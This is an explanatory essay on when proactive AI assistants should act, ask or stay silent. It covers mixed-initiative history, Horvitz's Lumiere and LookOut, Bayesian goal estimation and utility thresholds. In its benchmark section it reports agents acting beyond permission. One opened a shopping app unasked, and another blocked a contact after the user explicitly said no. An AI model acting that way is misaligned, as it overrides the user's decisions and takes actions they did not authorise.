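# When an assistant should act, ask or stay silent: the decision theory of mixed-initiative interaction, from one user to a group

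## What mixed-initiative interaction is and where it came from

Mixed-initiative interaction is interaction between a person and a computer system in which either may take the next step. In most software the person takes that step, for example by typing in a word processor or entering a search query. In an old-fashioned telephone menu the machine takes it, asking questions in a fixed order. Eric Horvitz, in *Reflections on Challenges and Promises of Mixed-Initiative Interaction* (2007), illustrates mixed-initiative interaction with a flight booking in which the system asks for the destination and the traveller interrupts to add a side trip. Horvitz, a researcher at Microsoft, extends the term beyond conversation to any problem that people and machines solve by interleaving their contributions. He also points out that a system may have a chance to help even when the user has given no explicit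 signal.

That last case is the hard one. Somebody who asks for help has already made clear that it is welcome, but a system that moves first can only guess what the person wants. A wrong guess distracts the person, wastes their time or does something worse.

### Speaking first and deciding to speak

An unprompted action is an action, message or question from a system that nobody has just asked for and that the system could have withheld. *Proactive Service Agents*, a September 2026 survey by Tang, Cao and colleagues, illustrates the second condition with a timer. A timer that the user set an hour ago goes off without a new request, but it makes no decision because the user already fixed the moment. A system does make a decision if it could have stayed silent but spoke because of what it had inferred about the user.

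Their full definition of a "proactive service intervention" has four conditions. The system introduces something that the user's instruction did not imply, such as an opportunity, a moment to act, a question or a commitment in the outside world. It has a real alternative, such as silence. It chooses based on beliefs about the user's aim, the surroundings and the consequences. It aims at a benefit that the user endorses or that the parties to the task share, which would exclude a pop-up whose only purpose is a sale.

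This definition excludes an alert that a protocol requires the system to send, because the system could not have stayed silent. It also excludes the choice of wording for an answer that somebody requested. A clarifying question counts if the system could have proceeded on an assumption instead, even though the user spoke first. Planning, long-term memory and tool use do not affect whether an action counts. A simple warning can be an unprompted action, and an elaborate agent may carry out an explicit request from start to finish without ever taking one.

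### From a geography tutor to a public debate

The term "mixed-initiative" dates at least to 1970 and comes from computer-assisted instruction. In the usual teaching program, a teacher wrote all the text, questions and anticipated answers in advance. That year, Jaime Carbonell proposed a program that drew instead on a network of facts, concepts and procedures, so that it could generate its own questions and also answer the student's. He called the result a mixed-initiative dialogue. His program, SCHOLAR, held such dialogues about geography.

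Researchers at Bolt Beranek and Newman (BBN) later tested which parts of a tutorial dialogue helped students learn. Their tutorial mode did better than the alternatives in three experiments, and the difference was significant in two. Most of the effect came from going over the material a second time in greater depth, as human tutors do. Letting the students ask questions added only a little. These few experiments covered only one kind of lesson, but they give some reason to doubt that sharing the initiative is valuable in itself.

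In the following decades researchers took the idea into automated planning, interface design and the study of dialogue, without agreeing on what it meant. David Novick and Stephen Sutton remarked in the 1990s that people think they can recognise mixed initiative even if they can't define it. According to Ramakrishnan, Capra and Pérez-Quiñones (2002), in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction = Mixed Computation*, they did insist that it requires an out-of-turn step that the other side did not expect, so taking turns is not enough, particularly in a hardwired order. Ramakrishnan and colleagues give the example of a telephone pizza service that asks what size the caller wants, and the caller says he would like sausage. A rigid program would stall. A mixed-initiative one lets the caller lead for a moment by noting the topping, then takes the lead back by asking about the size again, and later skips the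 question about toppings. In more elaborate forms, the system opens a side conversation to clear up a misunderstanding, or the parties negotiate over who should lead.

By 1999 the area was established enough for Marti Hearst to gather three essays on it in *Mixed-Initiative Interaction*. James Allen of the University of Rochester, who had worked for several years on systems that plan jointly with a person, contributed a classification of the issues that arise in dialogue. Hearst defined mixed initiative as a flexible strategy in which each party contributes what it does best at the most appropriate time. The definition is good, but a designer can't use it to determine when that time has come.

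Hearst was also responding to a dispute between Shneiderman and Maes (1997), who had debated in *Direct Manipulation vs Interface Agents*, at two conferences that year, whether software should leave every action to the user or act on the user's behalf. Ben Shneiderman of the University of Maryland defended direct manipulation, his own term from 1982 for interfaces with rapid, reversible actions, pointing and immediate feedback. He showed a program that displayed about 1,500 films on one screen and let the user narrow them down with sliders. In a display of 4,700 young offenders' cases, some odd streaks turned out to be a batch of drug arrests from one day in one county, and he doubted that anyone could program an agent to anticipate such patterns. But his central concern was responsibility. He thought that people who understand the display, can predict the system and feel in control will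 also take responsibility for their decisions. The organisers of CHI 97 (1997), which hosted the second debate, summarised his position as being that most people want control and a sense of accomplishment.

Pattie Maes of the MIT Media Laboratory argued for software agents, programs that are adapted to a user's habits, keep running while the user does something else, and take the initiative. Her laboratory's Letizia tracked which web pages a person read and looked ahead for linked pages of interest. Its Remembrance Agent displayed earlier e-mails from the sender of the message on the screen. Kasbah traded for its users, so a seller could tell an agent to ask $12 for a music CD, go no lower than $9 and hold out for two months. Maes argued that the Web was too large and changeable to lay out on a screen, that many of its new users had no training, and that people with too much to do delegate.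 She said she would not want to fix her car's engine herself even if it had a perfect interface.

Maes and Shneiderman disagreed less than the billing of their debate suggested. Maes called the approaches complementary and imagined an agent highlighting promising films inside Shneiderman's film browser. She also held that users must never feel out of control. Shneiderman conceded "half a point", welcoming adaptation below the surface, as when a car engine adjusts to the temperature, so long as the driver can still predict what the pedal will do. Maes attributed much of the remaining disagreement to the different problems they worked on, since he designed for trained professionals with orderly data and she designed for casual users of a disorderly Web.

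Maes and Shneiderman still disagreed about whether software should take visible steps that the user had not asked for. Maes accepted such steps where they saved work, while Shneiderman feared they would make software less predictable and leave it unclear who is responsible when things go wrong. He gave the example of someone who had borrowed his autofocus camera to photograph one of the debates. Almost every picture was useless because the camera had focused on the poster behind the speakers. Shneiderman was willing to take part of the blame for poor instructions, and thought the photographer and the manufacturer might each deserve a share.

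### Horvitz's answer to both sides

In *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999), Horvitz saw a place for both automation and direct manipulation. He argued that designers should not use complex reasoning machinery to patch a fundamentally poor design. Agents guessed badly at users' goals and acted at bad moments, their designers gave too little thought to costs and benefits, and users had too few ways to steer them or repair the results. But he also argued that designers should not confine themselves to direct manipulation where automated reasoning offers real gains. His essay *Uncertainty, Action, and Interaction*, in Hearst's collection, takes the same position. Horvitz proposed calculating, case by case, whether a step would leave the user better off than omitting it, given what the system has observed.

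The paper's twelve principles fall fairly easily into four groups. Two principles concern whether help is worth giving at all. An automated service should offer real value over what the user can do by hand, and the system should weigh the expected benefits and drawbacks of acting, which change with the context.

Three more deal with uncertainty and timing. Designers should assume that the system will often be uncertain about the user's goal and focus, and should give it a way to estimate them. The system should consider the user's attention and whether to delay a step until it would be less distracting. If it is still uncertain about something important, it can ask, but it has to take into account that the question may bother the user needlessly.

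Four principles reduce the harm from wrong guesses. Users need quick ways to call up a service that failed to appear and to dismiss one they don't want. An offer should time out by itself, and users should be able to refuse it with a natural gesture. A system that is unsure of the details should do less and do it correctly, for example by opening the calendar at the right week when it can't tell the day. Users should be able to complete or refine what the system has begun.

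The last three are that the assistant should behave by default with the courtesy people expect from a considerate assistant, remember recent exchanges so that the user can refer back to them, and keep learning from what the user does.

The paper keeps Shneiderman's demand for control in its principles about starting, stopping and refining, and it keeps Maes's agents as services that must prove useful each time. I don't think it resolves Shneiderman's worry about predictability.

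A system that acts on an internal estimate is less predictable than a button, because it may step in one day and hold back the next for reasons the user cannot see. Horvitz let users set the trigger points in LookOut, the e-mail and calendar assistant on which he tried out the principles, but that helps only the users who take the trouble. He had already faced the problem of guessing users' needs in the Lumiere project, whose research fed into Microsoft's Office Assistant with its animated paper clip.

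### Probability, utility and expected utility

The weighing of costs and benefits that Horvitz asks for has an exact form, and the decision to carry an umbrella is enough to show it. Three notions go into it. A probability is a number between 0 and 1 for how likely something is, given what one knows. A utility is a number for how good an outcome is for the person concerned; Horvitz uses a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The expected utility of a choice is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. Suppose a commuter rates the four possible outcomes like this (the numbers are invented):

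| | Rain | No rain |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Leave it at home | 0 | 1 |

If the chance of rain is 30%, taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.73, and leaving it has 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 1 = 0.70. The commuter should take it, although rain is less likely than not, because getting soaked is much worse than carrying a little extra weight. At a 20% chance, taking it has an expected utility of 0.72 and leaving it has 0.80, so the commuter should leave it at home.

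Two people with identical beliefs about the weather can rightly choose differently if they value the outcomes differently. A commuter who hardly minds getting wet might rate that outcome at 0.5 instead of 0. At the same 30% chance of rain, leaving the umbrella behind then has an expected utility of 0.85, so this commuter should leave it.

For an assistant, the user's goal takes the place of the weather, and the choice of whether to act takes the place of the umbrella. The goal probability, which Horvitz writes as p(G|E), is the system's probability that the user has goal G, given the evidence E it has observed. The utilities are the user's, so the system should act on its own only when it expects acting to be worth more to the user than doing nothing.

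### An appointment for one person, and for five

Horvitz's test case was the calendar. Suppose Ben writes to Anna, "Shall we go through the budget on Thursday at ten?" Anna's assistant processes the message as she opens it. It can open her calendar with a draft appointment filled in, ask whether she wants one, or stay silent. If she wants the appointment, the draft saves her from opening the calendar, finding the day, and typing in the time and subject. If she plans to decline or has already entered the meeting, the draft just interrupts her reading. Asking first is usually less annoying than showing an unwanted draft, but less convenient than showing a wanted one.

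In 1999 a wrong guess here irritated Anna only for a moment, because she could close the window. Assistants built on language models can do much more. Tang and colleagues describe agents that browse, write programs, operate graphical interfaces and change things outside the conversation. Such an assistant could send the invitations, book a room and move another meeting to make space. Tang and colleagues list false alarms, interruption, manipulation, exposure of private information and irreversible actions among the risks when such a system starts helping without being asked. Irreversible actions are a particular problem for Horvitz's principles, because four of the twelve are meant to make errors easy to correct. If the assistant mistakenly invites five colleagues, Anna can't make them forget the invitation, so the assistant has to judge correctly before sending it.

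Developers have also begun to put assistants into group chats. Suppose Ben posts the same line to a chat with Anna, Chloe, Dev, Ella and an assistant. Anna would like the appointment. Chloe has another meeting on Thursday at ten. Dev believes the group settled the budget last week and sees no reason to meet. Ella isn't involved in the budget and is concentrating on other work. Ben wants to know who is free before anything goes into a calendar. The assistant must now estimate five people's goals, some of which conflict, and an offer that saves Anna a minute also interrupts Ella's work.

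Kaur, Lyu and Shah (2026) think the calculation leaves out something more basic. In *Knowing Isn't Understanding*, they credit the mixed-initiative tradition with treating who should act, when and how strongly as the central problem. They discuss it alongside systems that predict a user's next need and systems that pursue a goal through many steps with little supervision, and object that all three take the task as given. An assistant might carefully weigh whether to offer Thursday at ten for a meeting without ever mentioning that nobody has collected the figures the meeting needs.

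The complaint is fair but incomplete. Expected utility only ranks the options it is given, so an option that nobody thought of gets no score. An assistant that noticed the missing figures would still face the older problem of whether to mention them, when, and to which of the five.

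## Estimating what the user wants

To weigh acting against staying silent, an assistant needs p(G|E), the probability that the user has goal G given evidence E. It has to estimate this probability from how common the goal is and how strongly the evidence points to it.

### From evidence to a probability

Bayes's rule combines the two:

p(G|E) = p(E|G) × p(G) / [p(E|G) × p(G) + p(E|not G) × p(not G)]

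Here p(G) is the base rate, the share of moments at which users have the goal. The terms p(E|G) and p(E|not G) are the probabilities of seeing the evidence when the user has the goal and when the user doesn't.

Suppose that spreadsheet users need help at 2% of moments. A detector catches 90% of those moments but also raises a false alarm at 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 moments, users need help at 20, and the detector catches 18 of them. The other 980 moments produce 49 false alarms. Only 18 of the 67 alarms are correct, so the probability that a user needs help when the alarm sounds is about 0.27, and an assistant that spoke up at every alarm would offer unneeded help almost three times out of four.

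When need is rare, reducing false alarms raises the figure far more than catching missed cases. Catching all 20 moments would raise it only to 0.29, whereas cutting false alarms from 5% to about 1.8% would raise it to 0.5.

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 2% is odds of 1 to 49, and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio, p(E|G)/p(E|not G). The alarm's likelihood ratio is 0.9/0.05 = 18, so the odds become 18 to 49.

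### Guessing through the keyhole

*The Lumière Project* (Horvitz, Breese and colleagues, 2013; first published in 1998) describes how Microsoft Research looked for clues with high ratios in the behaviour of people using Excel. It distinguishes goals, the tasks a person is focusing on, from needs, the information or automated steps that would save the person time or effort. For example, a person's goal may be to make a chart, and their need may be the name of the right menu.

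They wanted to know how well anyone could guess such needs by watching, so they ran a Wizard of Oz study, in which a hidden person plays the part of the machine. They gave people with varying skill in Excel spreadsheet tasks to do, and told them that an experimental help system would follow their work and occasionally guess how to help. The help really came from Excel experts in a separate room, who could see the subject's screen, including the mouse and the typing, but didn't know what the tasks were. The experts' typed advice appeared on a second monitor beside the subject's. Subjects and experts thought aloud while cameras recorded them.

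The experts could work out what people were trying to do, but they found it hard. They were typically unsure of the goal and of whether any particular help was worth giving, and sometimes they understood the goal only after a period of confusion.

The subjects knew that the system was experimental, yet they read its advice carefully and often took it seriously. Even when the advice was wrong, they often started trying the features it described. The experts took this as a sign that they had guessed correctly, so they gave more advice of the same kind, which misled the subjects further.

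Bayes's rule explains the mistake. Suppose an expert thinks there is a 20% chance that the subject wants a chart, and people who want a chart are ten times as likely to open the chart menu as people who don't. If the subject opens the menu unprompted, the probability rises to about 71%. But if the expert has just recommended the menu, subjects who don't want a chart may open it too. If 80% of those who want a chart and 70% of those who don't open it after the recommendation, the probability rises only to about 22%, because the click is now much weaker evidence.

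With practice, the experts offered advice more sparingly, broke it into small steps and phrased it conditionally ("if you are trying to do x, then..."), which lets users with a different goal ignore it.

Tests that leave out the user's reaction can't detect this problem. In *Robots That Take Initiative*, Patel and Chernova (2026) criticise researchers for testing household robots that anticipate needs against static data or models of people who behave the same whatever the robot does. When they used a language model to simulate a person who adapts to the robot, earlier methods performed far worse, and some made more work than they saved. Because the person was simulated, the size of the drop in a real home is uncertain.

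The Excel study also yielded six classes of clue. When users are searching for something, they scroll, open several menus or click on parts of the screen that do nothing. They show where their attention is by selecting an object or lingering over it. They may stop suddenly after a burst of activity. They may undo a step, or close a dialog box soon after opening it, which suggests that they didn't get what they wanted. They may take a long route where a shortcut exists. The sixth class is the content and structure of the document. The first versions of Lumiere made little use of it, because that would have required detailed common-sense knowledge.

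### How Lumiere weighed its clues

Excel supplied only low-level events, such as clicks, keystrokes and menu openings, and the researchers needed a special version of the program to get even those. They wrote a small language for defining patterns in the events, such as several events in a given order within a time limit, or no action for a set number of seconds. From these patterns they built observations such as "menu surfing" and "mouse meandering". They could also scale the time limits to each user's working speed.

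The observations went into a Bayesian network, a diagram in which arrows show which variables influence which, with probabilities attached. In one small part of it, the user's expertise and the difficulty of the task affect whether the user needs help. A user who needs help is more likely to pause and to search through the menus. The network also includes distraction as a cause of pauses, so evidence that the user has been distracted makes a pause a weaker sign that they need help.

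In an invented example, users pause at 60% of the moments when they need help and at 20% of the others, a ratio of 3. If they need help 2% of the time, a pause raises the probability of need to only about 6%. They also search the menus at 50% of the moments when they need help and at 5% of the others, a ratio of 10. A pause and a search together raise the probability to about 38%. Multiplying the ratios like this assumes that pauses and searches are independent, both when users need help and when they don't.

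Old clues can mislead, because somebody who searched the menus two minutes ago may have found the command since. For some clues in the Excel model, experts therefore set how long the clue kept its full force and how fast it faded afterwards, sometimes as a half-life counted in the user's actions. A fully faded clue has the same effect as one that never occurred. In the example, the search at first multiplies the odds by 10. Once it has fully faded, the multiplier is about a half, because the absence of a search is mild evidence that the user is fine, and the estimate falls from 38% to about 3%.

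The network covered about 40 kinds of problem. Identifying a user's problem doesn't settle whether they want help with it, so Lumiere separately estimated whether the user would like assistance at that moment. Horvitz, in *Lumiere Project*, also describes this as the probability that the user wouldn't mind being bothered. For example, an expert who is obviously building a chart may want no advice. It can also be obvious that a beginner is lost even when the system can't identify which of five problems is to blame.

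The system decided whether to offer unprompted help by estimating whether the user would welcome it. In one demonstration, a user searched several menus, selected the entire spreadsheet and paused. The estimated probability that help was welcome then passed a threshold that the user could adjust, and a small window with suggested topics appeared. If the user ignored the window, it closed with a short apology, and the system didn't offer help again until its list of likely topics had changed.

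### The paper clip

Microsoft released the Office Assistant, with its paper-clip character, in January 1997. Sinofsky and Chen (2019), in *Clippy*, recall its best-known line, "It looks like you're writing a letter." The product differed from the prototype in almost every respect that mattered for judging when to speak:

| | Lumiere prototype for Excel | Office Assistant in Office 97 |
|---|---|---|
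| Goals covered | About 40 problems in Excel | Up to thousands in each application |
| Knowledge of the user | A lasting profile of the user's skills | No lasting profile |
| Evidence from actions | Patterns of events over time, which fade with age | A few simple actions, only the most recent |
| The user's typed question | Combined with recent actions | Interpreted without recent actions |
| Unprompted help | Depends on the probability that the user wants it | Simple rules bring the character forward with tips |

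The Office team kept Bayesian inference for working out what users needed once they had asked for help, but left out the use of probability or expected utility to decide when to offer help unasked. Horvitz writes that his group was concerned when it heard about the plan for rule-based tips, because it expected the tips to distract people. *Son of paperclip*, a 2001 article in The Economist, also clears him of blame, since his original design used Bayesian methods to decide both when the character should appear and what it should advise. According to Computerwoche, many people hated the assistant, including some inside Microsoft. The company turned it off by default in Office XP and used the public's dislike of it to advertise the new version.

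This failure is weak evidence against Horvitz's theory, because the product omitted the part that decides when to interrupt, but it isn't evidence for the theory either. Horvitz had a stake in the matter, and neither he nor his co-authors report how often the prototype's unprompted offers were right or how people felt after weeks of receiving them. Better-timed pop-ups may or may not have annoyed people less.

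The episode suggests that a system can guess the task correctly and still make an unwelcome offer. Many people who saw the line about the letter probably were writing one, and most of them presumably knew how. The G in p(G|E) therefore has to mean "wants this help now", which is much rarer than "is writing a letter". Without a lasting profile, the assistant also had little basis for distinguishing a secretary who had written thousands of letters from a beginner. Applying the theory would also have required the product team to collect a long event history, keep a profile of each user and estimate probabilities for thousands of goals.

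### Language models as detectors

Language models remove much of that work. They can read the document, the email and the screen directly, including the content that Lumiere did not use, and nobody has to build a network for each application. But in tests from 2026 they still offer help far too often.

*ProAgentBench* (Tang, Tang and colleagues, 2026) uses recordings of more than 500 hours of real computer use, mostly by students. Models saw the previous five minutes of activity and judged whether the person needed assistance at that point. About half the test moments came just before the person turned to an AI system, and the rest were similar-looking moments when the person did not. With a plain prompt, the best model, DeepSeek-V3.2, was right 64.4% of the time, against 50% for a coin flip. It caught 81% of the moments of need, but only 60.8% of its alarms were right (its precision), which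 implies that it also raised an alarm at about 52% of the other moments. Qwen3-VL-Plus caught 97%, with false alarms at about 91% of the other moments.

DeepSeek-V3.2's alarm thus has a likelihood ratio of about 1.6. At a base rate of 2%, it would raise the probability of need only to about 3%, so it provides almost no information. The model might do better in real use, because the researchers deliberately chose hard cases for the moments without a need, and because people may welcome some help they never seek out.

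Asking the models to reason step by step gave mixed results. They tended to overthink simple situations and imagine future problems instead of judging what the person needed now. Training on examples of real behaviour helped more. With 741 of these examples, the accuracy of the small model Llama 3.1 8B rose from 57.3% to 74.0%. With the same number of synthetic examples, it rose to 62.1%.

Newer models also err towards doing too much. *HALO* (Pei, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in 400 invented scenarios with simulated e-mail, calendars, chats and files. Twenty annotators judged 8,000 responses and accepted silence where it was right. They accepted 72.88% of the responses from the best model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, and 69.75% of those from Claude Opus 5.5. Of all rejected responses, 61.2% came too early or went further than the evidence or the user's permission allowed.

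Those two models held back in about 30% of cases, while seven of the other eight did so in 5% or fewer. Restraint alone isn't enough. Qwen3.5-9B held back in about a fifth of cases but scored only 41.5%, partly because it often held back when the user needed help. Annotators accepted 59.0% of reminders from models that had opened relevant records or files, and 40.8% of the others. The gap shrank to about 9 points when Pei and colleagues compared responses at the same moments, so part of it came from differences between situations.

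*KnowU-Bench* (2026), a test of phone agents, includes two more striking failures. One agent imagined that the user wanted to shop, opened a shopping app and began browsing without asking. Another saw a message from "Bob" with his new number and asked whether it should act. The user explicitly said no, which is about the strongest evidence a system can get of what a user wants, but the agent still marked Bob as spam and blocked him.

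Tests often make the need for help much more common than it is in everyday life, which favours assistants that talk too much. In the test in *Relevance Does Not Imply Applicability* (2026), a suggestion is right in 68% of 315 situations. An assistant that always makes a suggestion gets 81.1 out of 100 on F1, a kind of average of precision and recall (the share of needs that the assistant catches). One model did this under three of the methods tested, raising a false alarm in all 100 situations that called for silence. If only 2% of situations called for a suggestion, the same policy would have an F1 score of about 4.

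In the same test, a new method cut false alarms to between 21% and 37% on three models, though it missed more needs than the always-suggesting approach did. *PRISM* (2026) reports false-alarm rates above 50% for earlier agents. Its method, which adjusts the threshold for intervening and sends only borderline cases to slower reasoning, had a rate of 22.9%, compared with 50.2% for a leading earlier agent. The reported scores are consistent with each other if this rate is the share of offers that were wrong. In that case, it would rise wherever people need help less often than in the test.

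### How far to trust the number

Horvitz's calculation needs a calibrated probability that the user has a particular goal, so a yes-or-no detector isn't enough. A system is calibrated if users have the goal in about 30% of the cases where it gives a probability of 30%, and likewise for every other probability.

Shaikh, Horvitz and colleagues (2025), in *Creating General User Models from Computer Use*, used language models to turn a person's e-mails or screenshots into statements about that person, each with a confidence between 0 and 1. When a wedding invitation appears on the screen, the system assigns 1.0 to "is invited to a friend's wedding" and 0.4 to "needs to buy or rent a suit". It revises its statements as evidence comes in. As in Lumiere, some evidence loses weight faster, so the system soon discounts that somebody is debugging a program but not that they are a doctoral student.

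Eighteen people judged statements drawn from their last 200 e-mails. They rated 76% correct, including all those to which the system gave its highest confidence. The system's Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if true, 0 if false), was 0.17, where lower is better. The researchers regard this as well calibrated, and the system's errors came mostly from too little confidence.

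That score is less impressive than it sounds, because a system that gave every statement a confidence of 0.76 would have scored about 0.18. In a five-day trial with five people's screens, 79% of the statements were correct, but the Brier score was 0.28, worse than the 0.25 that a constant confidence of 50% would have scored. The sample was tiny. Shaikh and colleagues prefer underconfidence to overconfidence because it makes an assistant more cautious, but it also makes the assistant hold back help that people would have wanted.

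Some errors came from evidence that wasn't about the user. One participant received a phishing e-mail, and the system inferred with fairly high confidence that the participant was interested in its topic. Anna's assistant could make the same kind of error when Ben proposes Thursday at ten, because his message is mainly evidence of what Ben wants.

A language model's stated confidence may also partly reflect learned rhetoric rather than its internal uncertainty. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) raises this possibility for factual answers and warns that calibration may not carry over to specialised domains. Good calibration on facts therefore gives little assurance of good calibration on one person's wishes. Developers can check the latter by recording how users respond to offers, but they would need to allow for people who follow a suggestion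 only because the assistant made it, as the subjects in the Excel study did.

### Different reasons for being unsure

An, Xuan and colleagues (2026) argue in *Vision* that an assistant should know why it is unsure, which even an accurate probability leaves out. Its estimate may come from the person's own history or from what other people tend to do. The remaining doubt may come from missing data or from a person whose choices vary from day to day.

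Two home assistants might both give a probability of 0.7 that Anna wants the blinds down. The first has watched her lower them on 70 of 100 sunny afternoons. The second has never observed her and relies on data from other households, which it weights as heavily as two afternoons of observing her. If she now refuses, the first assistant's estimate falls to 70/101, or about 0.69, and the second's to 1.4/3, or about 0.47.

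For a single decision with no chance to learn more, expected utility is the same for both assistants because it depends only on the 0.7. The source of the doubt matters when the assistant can ask or wait, because one answer from Anna would change the second estimate a lot but hardly change the first.

An and colleagues therefore suggest different responses. An assistant that relies on other people's habits might ask about a general preference, such as whether Anna usually wants the blinds closed when the sun reaches her desk. One that knows her habits but not the present situation might ask whether she is working at the screen now. If a sensor is temporarily unreliable, the assistant might wait for another reading. If Anna has no fixed preference, it should stop asking and choose something she can easily reverse.

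The proposal follows sensibly from the arithmetic, but An and colleagues offer it as a vision and report no trial with users. An assistant following it would have to distinguish its own lack of information from real variation in a person's behaviour, often after only a few observations. If Anna has lowered the blinds on two sunny afternoons out of four, she may have no fixed preference, or she may lower them only when she has a video call.

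## The threshold rule for acting, asking or doing nothing

Once an assistant has estimated p(G|E), it must decide whether that probability is high enough to act on. Suppose Ben's message about Thursday at ten leaves Anna's assistant 60% sure that she wants the appointment. Whether it should open her calendar and draft the appointment depends on how much a wanted draft would help her and how much an unwanted one would bother her. In his 1999 paper, Horvitz worked out the probability at which the expected help equals the expected bother.

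### Four outcomes and one threshold

Anna either has the goal, G, or doesn't, which Horvitz writes as ¬G. The assistant either acts, A, by opening a draft appointment, or does nothing, ¬A. Each of the four combinations has a utility for Anna. The numbers below are invented, like those in the later examples:

| | Anna wants the appointment (G) | Anna doesn't want it (¬G) |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant opens a draft (A) | u(A,G) = 1.0 | u(A,¬G) = 0.2 |
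| Assistant does nothing (¬A) | u(¬A,G) = 0.3 | u(¬A,¬G) = 1.0 |

Doing nothing when Anna wants the appointment still scores 0.3, because she can make it herself. An unwanted draft scores only 0.2, because it covers the message she is reading and she has to close it.

With p as shorthand for p(G|E), the two expected utilities are:

eu(A|E) = p × u(A,G) + (1 − p) × u(A,¬G) = 0.2 + 0.8p

eu(¬A|E) = p × u(¬A,G) + (1 − p) × u(¬A,¬G) = 1 − 0.7p

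Plotted against p, the expected utilities of acting and doing nothing are straight lines. The first rises, the second falls, and they cross at the action threshold, p*. Setting them equal gives 1.5p = 0.8, so p* is about 0.53. At p = 60%, acting has an expected utility of 0.68 and doing nothing has 0.58, so the assistant should open the draft.

Solving the same equation with letters instead of numbers gives the general rule:

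p* = C / (C + B), where C = u(¬A,¬G) − u(A,¬G) and B = u(A,G) − u(¬A,G)

C is what Anna loses if the assistant acts when she doesn't want it to, and B is what she gains if it acts when she does. Here C is 0.8 and B is 0.7. If she lost nine times as much from an unwanted draft as she gained from a wanted one, the threshold would be 0.9. The formula applies when both C and B are positive. If C is zero, the assistant should always act, and if B is zero, it should never act.

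Only the ratio of C to B matters, so doubling all four utilities or adding the same amount to each leaves p* unchanged. It also means that a system can compare p with a stored threshold instead of calculating expected utilities every time. Horvitz points out that a threshold picked by feel still implies a view of the costs and benefits. A user who sets it at 0.9 is in effect treating an unwanted action as nine times as bad as a wanted one is good.

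### Adding a question

The assistant can also ask Anna whether she wants the appointment. Horvitz calls this option dialog, D, and gives it two utilities, u(D,G) and u(D,¬G). If u(D,G) is 0.85, a little less than the utility of a wanted draft, and u(D,¬G) is 0.75, much more than that of an unwanted one, asking has an expected utility of 0.75 + 0.1p.

The line for asking crosses each of the other two, which gives two thresholds:

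- Between doing nothing and asking: 1 − 0.7p = 0.75 + 0.1p, so p = 0.25/0.8, or about 0.31.
- Between asking and acting: 0.75 + 0.1p = 0.2 + 0.8p, so p = 0.55/0.7, or about 0.79.

The assistant should therefore stay silent below 0.31, ask between 0.31 and 0.79, and act above 0.79. The expected utilities at three probabilities show the change:

| p | Do nothing | Ask | Act | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
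| 0.2 | 0.86 | 0.77 | 0.36 | Do nothing |
| 0.6 | 0.58 | 0.81 | 0.68 | Ask |
| 0.9 | 0.37 | 0.84 | 0.92 | Act |

If the assistant could only open a draft or do nothing, it would open one at 60%. When it can also ask, it should ask instead. The old threshold of 0.53 no longer has any effect, because it lies inside the range where asking is best.

Asking has its greatest advantage at p = 0.53, where it scores about 0.80 and acting and doing nothing tie at about 0.63. If both of its utilities fell by 0.10, perhaps because the question appeared in a window that blocked the rest of the screen, the range where asking is best would shrink to between 0.44 and 0.64. If both fell by more than about 0.18, asking would never be the best choice, and the assistant would again use the single threshold between doing nothing and acting.

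Tang and colleagues generalise this to any number of options. If each option's expected utility is a straight line in p, the best option at any probability is the one whose line is highest, and the choice can change only where two lines cross. An option whose line is never the highest can be ignored. Suppose the assistant could also open Anna's calendar at the right week without drafting anything, with a utility of 0.95 if she wants the appointment and 0.5 if she doesn't. It should then ask between 0.31 and 0.71, open the week between 0.71 and 0.86, and draft the appointment above that. If opening the week had a utility of only 0.9 when she wants the appointment, asking or drafting would always be better.

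### How circumstances move the thresholds

The utilities depend on what the user is doing, so the thresholds change even if the probability stays the same. Horvitz gives three examples. An unwanted action does more harm when the user is concentrating on something else, and less when the new window fits on the screen without covering their work. Not helping a user who wants help does more harm when they are in a hurry.

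Changing the utilities in Anna's example shows how far each circumstance could move the thresholds. The last row adds an action that she can't undo, such as sending invitations to five colleagues:

| Situation | Changed utilities | p* without asking | Silent below | Acts above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | None | 0.53 | 0.31 | 0.79 |
| Deep in other work | u(A,¬G) falls to 0, u(D,¬G) to 0.6 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 0.80 |
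| Plenty of screen space | u(A,¬G) rises to 0.5 | 0.42 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| In a hurry | u(¬A,G) falls to 0.1 | 0.47 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| Action can't be undone | u(A,¬G) falls to −5 | 0.90 | 0.31 | 0.97 |

The −5 is outside Horvitz's scale of 0 to 1, but rescaling all the utilities to fit that scale would not change the thresholds.

When Anna is in a hurry, the assistant should ask at a lower probability of G, but the threshold for acting instead of asking stays the same. That threshold doesn't depend on u(¬A,G), which is the utility of doing nothing when she has the goal. It would fall only if the hurry also made the question more of a nuisance. If u(D,G) also dropped to 0.7, for example, the assistant should act when the probability of G is above 0.65.

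Making an action irreversible mainly widens the range in which the assistant should ask. It should ask about the invitations as readily as about a draft, but it should almost never send them without asking.

*ITO* (Hu, Sumpter and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that guesses what each open browser tab is for, such as planning a trip or caring for a pet turtle, and groups the tabs accordingly. An expert who evaluated it considered the grouping low-risk because anyone can drag a misplaced tab to another group, but would have wanted "even stronger confidence" before letting such a system close tabs.

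The same algebra applies to a language-model agent deciding whether to hand over a task. In *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026), a cheaper "junior" agent can pass its work to a more reliable "senior" one. Suppose the senior is right 90% of the time, calling it costs 1 unit and a mistake costs 10. At the last step, the junior should hand over if its own chance of being right is below 0.9 − 1/10 = 0.8. If a mistake cost only 2, the threshold would be 0.4. The threshold is higher earlier in the task, because the cost of the remaining steps makes it less attractive for the junior to finish the job itself.

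### LookOut

LookOut, Horvitz's e-mail and calendar assistant, works inside Microsoft Outlook. When the user opens a message that it hasn't yet analysed, a classifier uses the header, subject and body to estimate the probability that the user will want to schedule something or look at the calendar. Horvitz initially trained the classifier on about 1,000 messages, half of them relevant to the calendar.

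That even split probably doesn't match anyone's inbox. If only one message in twenty calls for the calendar, but the classifier treats the two kinds as equally common, a message it rates at 80% should be rated at about 17%. In Anna's example, the assistant would open a draft at 80% but stay silent at 17%. Horvitz doesn't mention a correction for this, although LookOut could reduce the error over time by learning from the user's own mail. It recorded a message as relevant if the user turned to the calendar within a set time of reading it.

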